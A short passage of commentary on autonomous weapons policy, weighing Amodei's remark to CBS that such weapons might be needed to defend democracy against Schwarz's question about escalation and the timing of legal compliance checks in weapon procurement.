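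Amodei suggested one reply to Schwarz when he told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. Asking good questions would not protect a country in that position, and rules about compliance might at least save some civilians. But its adversaries can reason in the same way, and each side would then see the other's precautions as evidence of a threat. That could lead to the more violent future Schwarz asks about, so the reply makes her question more urgent. Defence ministries could consider her question before they write a weapon's specification, because the government has usually paid for the weapon by the time engineers are testing whether it complies with the law.
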